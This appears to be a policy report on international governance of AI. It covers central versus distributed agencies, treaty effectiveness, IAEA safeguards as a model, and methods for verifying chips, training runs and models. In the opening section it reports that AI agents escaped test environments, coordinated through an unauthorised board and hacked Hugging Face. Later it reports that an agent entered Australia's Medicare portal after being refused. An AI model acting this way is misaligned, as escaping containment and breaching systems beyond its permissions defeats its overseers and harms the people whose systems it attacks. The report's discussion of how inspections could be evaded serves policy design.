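**Uncontrollable or uncontainable systems.** This condition requires only the "prospect" that someone will develop such systems. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On a plain reading, that meets the condition. Better security might have contained these agents, but the UN's Scientific Panel traced part of the danger to current training methods, which are harder to fix than security.

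**Systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state.** The known cases do not meet this condition, since investigators have linked both the Hugging Face and the Medicare breaches to OpenAI. But Australia knew who was responsible only because OpenAI told it, and an agent that nobody had traced would not appear among the known cases.

The Advisory Body saw no signs of superintelligence in the systems of 2024. Models have become far more capable since then, but the Advisory Body did not say which abilities would count as signs or who should judge. If governments that want an agency say the signs have appeared, those that don't want one can respond by asking for a definition.

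So at least one of the three conditions has probably been met, and political interest in AI has grown too. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches in 2022. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of control. The heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman, asked the UN that day to find a way to regulate the technology, according to NPR's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

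The American position did not change as opinion shifted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. It is harder to argue now than in 2024 that the risks do not yet justify an agency with strong powers. The main obstacle is that such an agency would need the consent of the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies.

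The Advisory Body warned that a response may come too late if states wait for a threat to emerge. Political timing is another reason to prepare early. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider plans for international control that would normally have looked extreme. Those plans failed, but states adopted the 1986 convention, which required much less of them, within months of Chernobyl. A government that wants an AI agency would do well to have a short draft ready before the next serious accident.

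### One central body or many

States that want more international governance of AI could put one organisation in charge or rely on a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body leading them. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp use the history of other fields to set out the trade-offs.

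**Authority** is one reason to prefer a central body. Members have more reason to obey an organisation that controls something they need, and other institutions have to take its rules into account. Taking part in one body also requires fewer staff. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow ten forums, so small states lose influence when the work is split among many.

One argument against a central AI agency is that large organisations are slow to create and hard to reform, and a single member can sometimes disable one. The World Trade Organization's highest court has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, and countries that had relied on it had to improvise a substitute. If a central AI agency failed like this, there might be nothing else to take over its work.

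A central body also has to balance strict rules against wide membership, because important states stay out if the rules are demanding, and rules that every state can accept may achieve little.

**Forum shopping**, in which governments take an issue to whichever institution suits them best, can have good or bad results. In the 1980s and 1990s rich countries moved much of the negotiation over patents and copyright into trade talks, where they had more leverage over poorer ones. But supporters of a ban on landmines left the UN's deadlocked disarmament talks in 1996 and had a treaty the next year. A single AI agency could deter governments from changing forums to gain leverage, but it might also prevent them from doing so to get past a deadlock.

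Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that the result depends on how a central body is designed, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick go further in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expect no single institution to cover a technology with so many uses, and want governments to focus on making the various bodies work together. Huw Roberts and colleagues similarly argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that strengthening existing institutions is the better option, because rivalry between states and those institutions' weaknesses would hamper a new central body.

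The weak point in this position is that somebody has to coordinate. The Advisory Body, which also used the term regime complex, wanted a small UN office to be the "glue", but states gave the work to an office with a much wider remit. Since 2024, states have added WAICO, the Paris Call and the US–China dialogue, and no one is responsible for coordinating them.

Whether a new agency is needed probably depends on the function. Several bodies can study AI or train officials at once without much harm, and scientists writing rival reports may even catch each other's mistakes. Emergency warnings should have one list of contacts, so that a company that finds a breach knows whom to notify. A limit on dangerous training also needs a single set of rules, or developers will move to a country in the group with the most lenient ones. One can therefore support a regime complex for AI in general and a central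 body for one or two tasks.

### Human rights or catastrophic risk

A new agency would also need a mandate, which determines what its staff look for. People who want such an agency tend to be concerned about either human rights violations or large-scale disasters.

An agency with a human rights mandate would look at systems in use, such as welfare software and facial recognition. It would investigate complaints of discrimination, surveillance or censorship. It would have established law to apply. It would also have strong support, because of the five principles on which the Advisory Body consulted, the one anchoring AI governance in human rights and other international law was the most popular with governments, companies and campaigners. But it might be able to do little about a model still in training, which has not yet harmed anyone. Its staff would mostly be lawyers, who could not tell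 whether a model can help to make a biological weapon.

An agency with a catastrophic-risk mandate would monitor only the few companies that train frontier models, so it could be fairly small. It would need engineers, secure computers and access to models before their release. However, it would not address most of the harm AI now causes people, since a program that wrongly cuts off thousands of pensions may be simple software that falls far below any training-compute threshold. It would also offer little to most of the UN's members, which put capacity-building first.

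The two mandates also require different ways of working. A human rights body relies on publicity, while a safety inspectorate would have to keep quiet about how a model could be misused. Powers that states grant to prevent catastrophe can also threaten rights, for example if an agency asks governments to monitor everyone who rents a large number of chips.

The Medicare breach would have fitted neither mandate well. Investigators found no individual victim, so a human rights body would have had little to pursue. Albanese called the direct effects minor, so an agency for catastrophes might have set the case aside. Yet the breach was a useful warning about how AI agents behave when a website refuses them. Whichever mandate states choose, they should let the agency collect reports of incidents that did little damage.

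Two bodies that share incident reports, one for threats to peace and one for grave breaches of human rights, look more practical than a single agency, especially as human rights bodies already exist and mainly lack money. The Advisory Body's sketch puts both mandates in the same sentence. One agency could in principle hold both, but it would have to choose between them in each year's budget, and the one with richer backers would usually get priority.

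### How often treaties and organisations succeed

Even a treaty that gives an agency a well-chosen function may change nothing. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Of the design choices open to negotiators, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve results in those fields.

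This is the best general evidence available, but it has limits. States choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ in ways that are hard to separate from the treaty's effect. A treaty can also change behaviour in countries that never join, which makes its effect look smaller when members are compared with non-members. The finding on enforcement may be partly due to governments accepting penalties more readily when they already mean to comply. And an average doesn't show individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade with non-members and has eliminated nearly all use of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers.

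Organisations have a mixed record too. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of international organizations* (2020) that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations that states had founded since 1815 no longer existed. Julia Gray examined international economic organisations in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) and judged about 52% to be alive, 10% dead and 38% "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. If Gray's figures applied to a new AI organisation, it would have roughly an even chance of doing its job, but many of her cases were regional trade groups, so the figures may not carry over to a technical agency.

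Gray found that organisations do better when their staff are capable and have some independence, and that an attractive location helps them to recruit. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the UN. This is another reason to give simple tasks to an existing organisation that works well, and to found a new one only for functions, such as verification, that no global body can yet take on.

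Like the 1986 convention, the small notification treaty that would have helped Australia would include no penalties of its own. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties of this kind have the poorest record. Governments could make up for this by fining developers under national law, as Australia plans to do, and leave the international office to run the contact list and forward the reports.

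## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and whether AI could be inspected in the same way

People who want an agency that can check what AI developers do usually take the IAEA as their model. The IAEA has 180 member states, and its inspectors regularly enter sites that governments would rather keep private. But states took eleven years to create it after their first plan for nuclear control, which failed, and gave its inspectors broad powers only later.

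### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946, ten months after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for nuclear energy to the UN. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

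Within days, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then agree on controls. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb and let in foreign inspectors while the United States still had its own. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Among the studies that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, fears for sovereignty and domestic politics for its failure. An AI treaty that froze development while American companies were ahead would presumably look much the same to China. Hiroshima did not unite governments, although critics of the nuclear analogy often imply that it did when they point out that AI has had no comparable event.

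President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. He dropped the idea of international ownership and proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to a new agency, which would supply it to others for electricity, medicine and farming. States approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The agency never supplied much material, because countries preferred to buy directly from suppliers, but the promise to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully remained. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the agency's first inspection guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

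The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made inspection a general requirement. Every country that joined had to give up nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check all its nuclear material, except the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China). Those five could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the deal became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

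### Benefits in return for guarantees

Under Article II of its Statute, the IAEA must try to speed up and widen the use of atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes.

A country that gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspectors gets help with reactors, cancer treatment and crops in return, and some assurance that its neighbours are keeping the same promise. Most IAEA members have no nuclear power station, so the help is a large part of what they get for their dues. For 2026, the agency expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation, compared with €171.4 million for verification in its regular budget, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

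Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same double task, with training, computing power and joint projects as the benefits. This would suit the many governments that put capacity-building first. However, the nuclear bargain transfers badly to AI in one respect, because the countries that accepted full inspection were the ones without the weapon. The IAEA explains that in the five nuclear-weapon states it applies safeguards only at "selected facilities" under voluntary agreements.

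For frontier AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China, which are both among those five. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore have to do something in these two countries that the IAEA has never done there. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles. For thirteen years, each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, without relying on an international agency.

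### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Suppose a country opens a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium.

The government first declares the plant by giving the IAEA its design and a list of all the nuclear material in the country. Inspectors then compare the building with the design.

The operator then keeps **accounts**, much as a bank does. About once a year it stops work, measures everything on site and calculates:

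*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If the plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 800 kg and shipped 780 kg, it should now hold 120 kg. If it holds only 114 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. The shortfall may be only measurement error, because if the operator can measure the plutonium passing through only to within 1%, the error could be about 8 kg.

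But 8 kg is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors at a large plant therefore cannot tell from the accounts alone whether a bomb's worth of material is missing. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

**Seals and cameras** make up for some of this. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Cameras record what moves between visits. Together they give inspectors what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, so they don't have to measure everything again each time.

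During an **inspection**, staff count containers, compare serial numbers with the accounts, measure a random sample and wipe surfaces for traces of material that should not be there. They visit more often when the material could be turned into a weapon more quickly. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran.

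If the figures do not add up, inspectors ask for an explanation and more access. If that fails, the agency's head reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. The Board can vote to find the country in breach of its obligations, and it then reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can cut off the IAEA's own assistance, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

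The whole system is quite cheap. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, of whom a few hundred are inspectors. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities, and it drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The verification budget works out to roughly €130,000 per facility.

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. The agency also reports a total budget of €759 million, but about €188 million of that is for work that donors have yet to fund. Members froze the regular budget in cash terms for 2026, a cut of 3.8% after inflation. The G-77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries, said the draft for 2027 meant another cut of the same size. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high.

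### The record in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq had joined the NPT and passed its regular inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done at the site the IAEA had been visiting. The regular inspectors had counted correctly, but their job was to check only the material that Iraq declared.

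The Board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. Those that sign must also declare mines, research and equipment factories, let inspectors into more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and allow them to take environmental samples. The EU told the Board in a recent statement that these protocols are indispensable for assurance that countries have no undeclared material. By its count, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, and was still evaluating another 63 that had a protocol in force.

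In **North Korea**, inspectors found almost at once that the government's declaration was wrong. It declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council asked the government to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the programme for eight years, then collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

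**Iran** hid enrichment work for nearly two decades, until an exile group revealed two Iranian sites in 2002. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions by 2010 (IAEA, 2026). In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted more intrusive inspections than any other country had at the time. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreed limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran later exceeded the limits and removed monitoring cameras.

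On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, when inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States later joined the bombing. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

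The IAEA also cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%. That material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and the agency should normally check it every month. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the UK government and its Western allies, notes that the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about this material for 2025.

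In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Earlier in November, Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It had also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn. Iran has obvious reasons to hide its uranium, but any government that hands over a list of its data centres could also complain about confidentiality, because a rival could use the list to plan air strikes.

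The IAEA has had clearer successes. For example, it checked South Africa's account of the six bombs the country had built and dismantled, and other governments mostly believe its yearly conclusions. Belfield considers the agency remarkably successful on the whole. But many of the 175 countries it draws conclusions about never wanted a bomb, so they are weak evidence of how well safeguards stop a government that does. Better instruments would have made little difference in the three hard cases, because inspectors lacked the right to look in Iraq, and in North Korea and Iran they lost access after they had raised the alarm.

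### What an AI inspectorate would check

Akash Wasil and colleagues set out ten methods in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) and sorted them by what the inspected country has to provide. Satellites, whistleblowers and energy data can be used without its permission. Visits to data centres, chip factories and developers need its consent, and some other methods need changes to the chips. Later studies examine in more detail where each method fails.

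An inspectorate could examine four things.

| What inspectors check | Possible today | Needs new hardware | Company secrets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Site visits, sales records, satellite images of large sites | Location checks that resist tampering | Few: numbers of chips and site layouts |
| Training runs | Power readings, billing records, interviews with staff | Meters on chips, trusted devices on the network | Code, data and saved copies of the model |
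| Model tests | Tests with the developer's consent | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | The model itself |
| Incident records | Reading logs, interviewing engineers | Logs that the company cannot alter | Security weaknesses and customers' data |

#### Chips and data centres

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. An agency could number each chip, register its owner and inspect it on site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists live video tours directed by an auditor and short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips. A buyer who has secretly resold the chips cannot comply. Such checks would help enforce American export rules now and could serve as a trial for a treaty.

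Finding unregistered chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have an owner that Epoch could name. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for.

Large data centres can be identified from space by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one analysis for this, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap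 and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can.

#### Training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that resembles nuclear accounting. The developer declares the computing work it has done. Inspectors use the site's power consumption to estimate how much computing took place, check that the declared work adds up to that total, and rerun samples of the work to see whether the results match.

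The method has the same weakness as the plutonium accounts. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the inspectors' estimate is off by 10%, they could miss 3.1 × 10^25 operations, about three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Baker and colleagues list improving these estimates among the problems researchers still have to solve.

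Software can also recognise AI training from a site's power and network use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a test in which such software was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer who disguises the training.

Other methods need new equipment. Meters built into chips would take leading manufacturers 18 months to four years to develop, and perhaps four more years to spread widely enough, according to an estimate in the same study. If the work began now, the meters might be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices outside the chips could come sooner because technicians could add some of them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture traffic on the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world, in a form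 that both sides could trust and check later.

Like the IAEA's seals, this equipment may not need to be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell if somebody has tampered with it.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and use chip features, network devices and power sensors. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. These could start with little preparation, but their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

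#### Model tests and incident records

Inspectors have to test a model to learn whether it can help someone attack a power grid, because a count of operations does not show this. National AI institutes already run such tests with developers' consent. An international agency could adopt this existing practice if it had a legal right to the model and a way to confirm that the company had not handed over a less dangerous version. Chips have protected modes that could in principle certify which model is running, but they cannot yet do this for a whole cluster.

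Testing models also requires more trust than counting chips, because an inspector who can copy a frontier model could steal a product worth billions. The safest arrangement is probably for inspectors to run their tests on the developer's premises, on machines that both sides have examined, and to take away only the results.

Researchers have given incident records less attention, though checking them would require the least new technology. Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's operating records with its accounts. AI inspectors could similarly pick a random week and ask to see every attempt by an agent to get round a block. Such a check might have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to record its agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal. But inspectors would see only what the company had logged, and the logs may contain customers' private work.

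### The arithmetic of a compute limit

Many proposals would have an agency inspect only training runs above a certain number of operations. The number of chips in such a run is:

*chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)*

To reach a limit of 10^26 operations in a run of 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), a developer would need about 32,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100. The chips would draw roughly 32 megawatts, so satellites should be able to find the site.

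However, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement shrinks quickly even without better chips.

| Years later | Chips for the same capability | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32 MW | A large data centre that satellites can find |
| 1 | 5,400 | 5 MW | A site below the size that satellites find reliably |
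| 2 | 900 | 0.9 MW | A building with a hospital's cooling equipment |
| 3 | 150 | 0.15 MW | One or two shipping containers |

The site would fall below 10,000 chips after about eight months, less time than states took to agree on the rules for the UN's scientific panel.

The limit of 10^26 operations is already out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. An agency with this limit would have had no reason to inspect them. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could not have told which models fell under the limit.

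The table probably exaggerates how easily a developer could hide. The sixfold rate is an estimate from past benchmarks and may not last, and some improvements may work only in large runs. A secret developer would also have to know the latest methods, and finding them takes many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An agency could therefore monitor the total number of chips a developer controls instead of the size of each run.

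The agency could also lower the limit every year. To keep pace with a sixfold annual improvement, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 after two years. Far more companies and universities would then come under inspection, and at some point the agency could no longer visit them all. How low the limit has to go depends on the danger. If states fear that one country will get far ahead, inspectors can concentrate on the largest clusters. But a model that can help make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after more capable models appear, so a limit meant to contain that danger would have to keep falling.

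### Four objections to the nuclear analogy

#### AI has no scarce material

Uranium-235 is hard to produce and gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Software has neither property, so there may be nothing for an inspector to control.

The best argument that AI could be inspected is that training needs advanced chips, which are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. By Belfield's count, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agency could register new chips at the factory and would then have to search only for those already sold.

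This works while production stays concentrated and training needs many chips. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Smuggling is also a problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, about as many as the second row of the table requires.

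#### Private companies own the technology

Private ownership need not rule out inspection. Companies build most frontier AI and guard its details, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. But the IAEA has inspected privately owned nuclear plants for decades, under national laws that oblige the owners to let inspectors in.

Secrecy has not prevented inspections either. In the early 1980s, governments with centrifuge plants agreed to let the IAEA visit the centrifuge halls at short notice, under rules that protected the designs. Trade secrets therefore call for careful inspection design, but they do not rule inspections out. A leak would matter more for AI, though, because someone who steals centrifuge drawings still has to build a factory, while someone who steals a model's file can use it the same day on rented chips.

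#### Anyone can copy a finished model

Unlike plutonium, a model's file can be copied, so once it is public, an inspector learns very little from knowing where every official copy is. Safety training does not help much, because users can remove it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than $0.20.

An agency would therefore have to act before release. Belfield compares training to enrichment, the slow and expensive stage at which inspectors can still intervene. The agency's inspectors could test a model during and after training and check that the developer protects the model file from theft.

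Gomes argues instead that restricting open models pushes people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. He would let the models' files circulate and put the checks in the chips that run them, under a body with a role like the IAEA's. That could work for large-scale use, which still needs many chips, but not for small models that run on a laptop. For those, an agency could at best delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

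#### Civil and military AI look the same

The uranium fuel at Iran's Bushehr reactor is enriched to 4.5%, while weapons need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. No similar measurement distinguishes an AI model used to plan deliveries from one used to plan air strikes, and the same data centre can run both.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to separate, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The IAEA can still inspect because it checks where the material is and how enriched it is, not what the government intends. An AI agency could likewise apply a rule that does not depend on purpose, such as a ban on training models above a certain size without specified safety tests. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, considers verification for AI manageable if states focus on chips and develop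 the methods in advance.

A rule like that would have to apply to military data centres as well, or a government could move a forbidden training run into one. There is a precedent for inspecting military sites, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at their missile plants. But governments have so far kept military AI out of both the Council of Europe's convention and the mandate of the UN's scientific panel.

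## Aviation, shipping, finance, climate, physics and chemical weapons bodies as models

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency, but other international bodies have more experience with some of the problems AI raises, such as companies that guard trade secrets and governments that regulate badly. None of them does everything an AI agency might have to do, but a designer can copy individual mechanisms if the conditions that make each one work also hold for AI.

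### ICAO: auditing the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states. Its Council of 36 governments uses a two-thirds vote to adopt standards for matters such as pilots' licences and aircraft maintenance. Each member then writes the standards into national law and enforces them itself, and ICAO does not inspect aircraft or airlines.

A government that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard may opt out. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, Article 38 of the organisation's founding treaty requires the government to notify ICAO immediately of the difference. The right to opt out makes strict standards easier to adopt, because a state has little reason to block a rule it can decline. But other countries need to know who has opted out, and ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight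 Audit Programme* found that only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying their differences.

ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. In recent audits its teams drew on a list of 790 questions, for example whether the authority has enough inspectors and follows up on the defects they find. The score is:

*effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100*

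A country scores 70% if 700 questions apply to it and the auditors are satisfied with 490 of its answers. The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*.

ICAO (2025) lists both China and the United States among the countries it audited in 2024. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in those two countries. Governments probably find it easier to admit auditors who examine a ministry's procedures than inspectors who examine a secret site.

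#### Market access

ICAO cannot punish a country that falls short of its standards, but countries with large aviation markets can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against those standards. When it gave Costa Rica a failing grade, the FAA announced that the country's airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. The European Union goes further and bans airlines. It had banned 154 by June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Flymag reports that 126 of them were from 16 states whose regulators the EU considers inadequate, so a well-run airline can lose access because of its country's regulator.

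This pressure seems to work. According to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), two thirds of the foreign authorities had deficiencies when the FAA first assessed them, but by 2022 about 90% of rated countries met the standards. The second figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the FAA removes countries from its list once their airlines stop flying to the United States. Progress can be slow. Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off the European list in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) attributes this to twenty years of improvement in the country's oversight.

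#### Where the pressure fails

Market pressure does not work on a country that has already lost access to the market. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it registered aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies that were still on foreign registers, which left it unclear who was responsible for their safety. ICAO published a "significant safety concern" that June. More than three years later the warning was still in place, and Russia dismissed it as political in *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025). Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, so the warning did Russia little further harm.

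ICAO's procedure for disputes between states is weaker still. In May 2025 its Council found that Russia had broken the aviation treaty when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in July 2014. ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of such a dispute. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, according to the American Society of International Law.

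Audits are also infrequent. ICAO completed 36 full audits in the three years to 2024, and at that rate it would need about sixteen years to visit every member once. States make this worse by asking for postponements. The audits show that 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays more.

#### What an AI agency could copy

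An AI agency could audit national AI regulators and publish the scores. Countries with large markets could then refuse AI services from countries whose regulators fail. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) cites ICAO as a body that monitors whether jurisdictions adopt good regulations, and notes that future rules may limit access to powerful AI where governance is inadequate.

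However, an airline needs permission to land abroad, while an AI developer in the United States or China can do well from its home market alone. Most countries also have no AI regulator with the staff to test a frontier model, so there would be little to audit at first. And the right to file differences would defeat a limit on dangerous training, because any country that opted out could build the dangerous model.

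### The IMO: enforcement in port

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets rules for ships in much the same way, and the country where a ship is registered has to enforce them. Shipowners can choose that country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, though few of the owners live there. A registry earns fees from each ship, which gives it a reason to be lenient. AI developers could likewise look for a country that enforces the rules leniently.

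Shipping's partial remedy is to inspect foreign ships in port. European authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. They also publish lists of registries with good and bad records, and inspect ships from the bad ones more often. The port country does not need the registry's cooperation, and it applies the same standards to ships from countries that never joined the treaty.

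For AI, the equivalent of the port is the market where a developer sells its service. A government could insist on testing a foreign model before local customers use it. This would offer less protection against a model that the developer uses only internally, because it is never sold in that market.

The IMO's method for updating rules may be even more useful. Under its main safety treaty, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Before this "tacit acceptance" procedure, two thirds of the parties had to explicitly approve each amendment, and none of the six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of the treaty ever took effect. An AI treaty could use tacit acceptance to lower a compute threshold every year without new ratification.

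Large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation. The IMO's rules on ship design are part of the reason, along with American law and better navigation.

Tacit acceptance only helps once members have adopted an amendment. In April 2025 an IMO committee voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions. The United States then threatened the plan's supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. In October, when the plan was up for adoption, members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Similar pressure could also break up a majority for limits on AI.

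### The Financial Action Task Force: lists that cost money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an informal body that combats money laundering, has issued forty recommendations but cannot fine anyone. Regional partner bodies also apply the recommendations, which therefore reach more than 200 jurisdictions.

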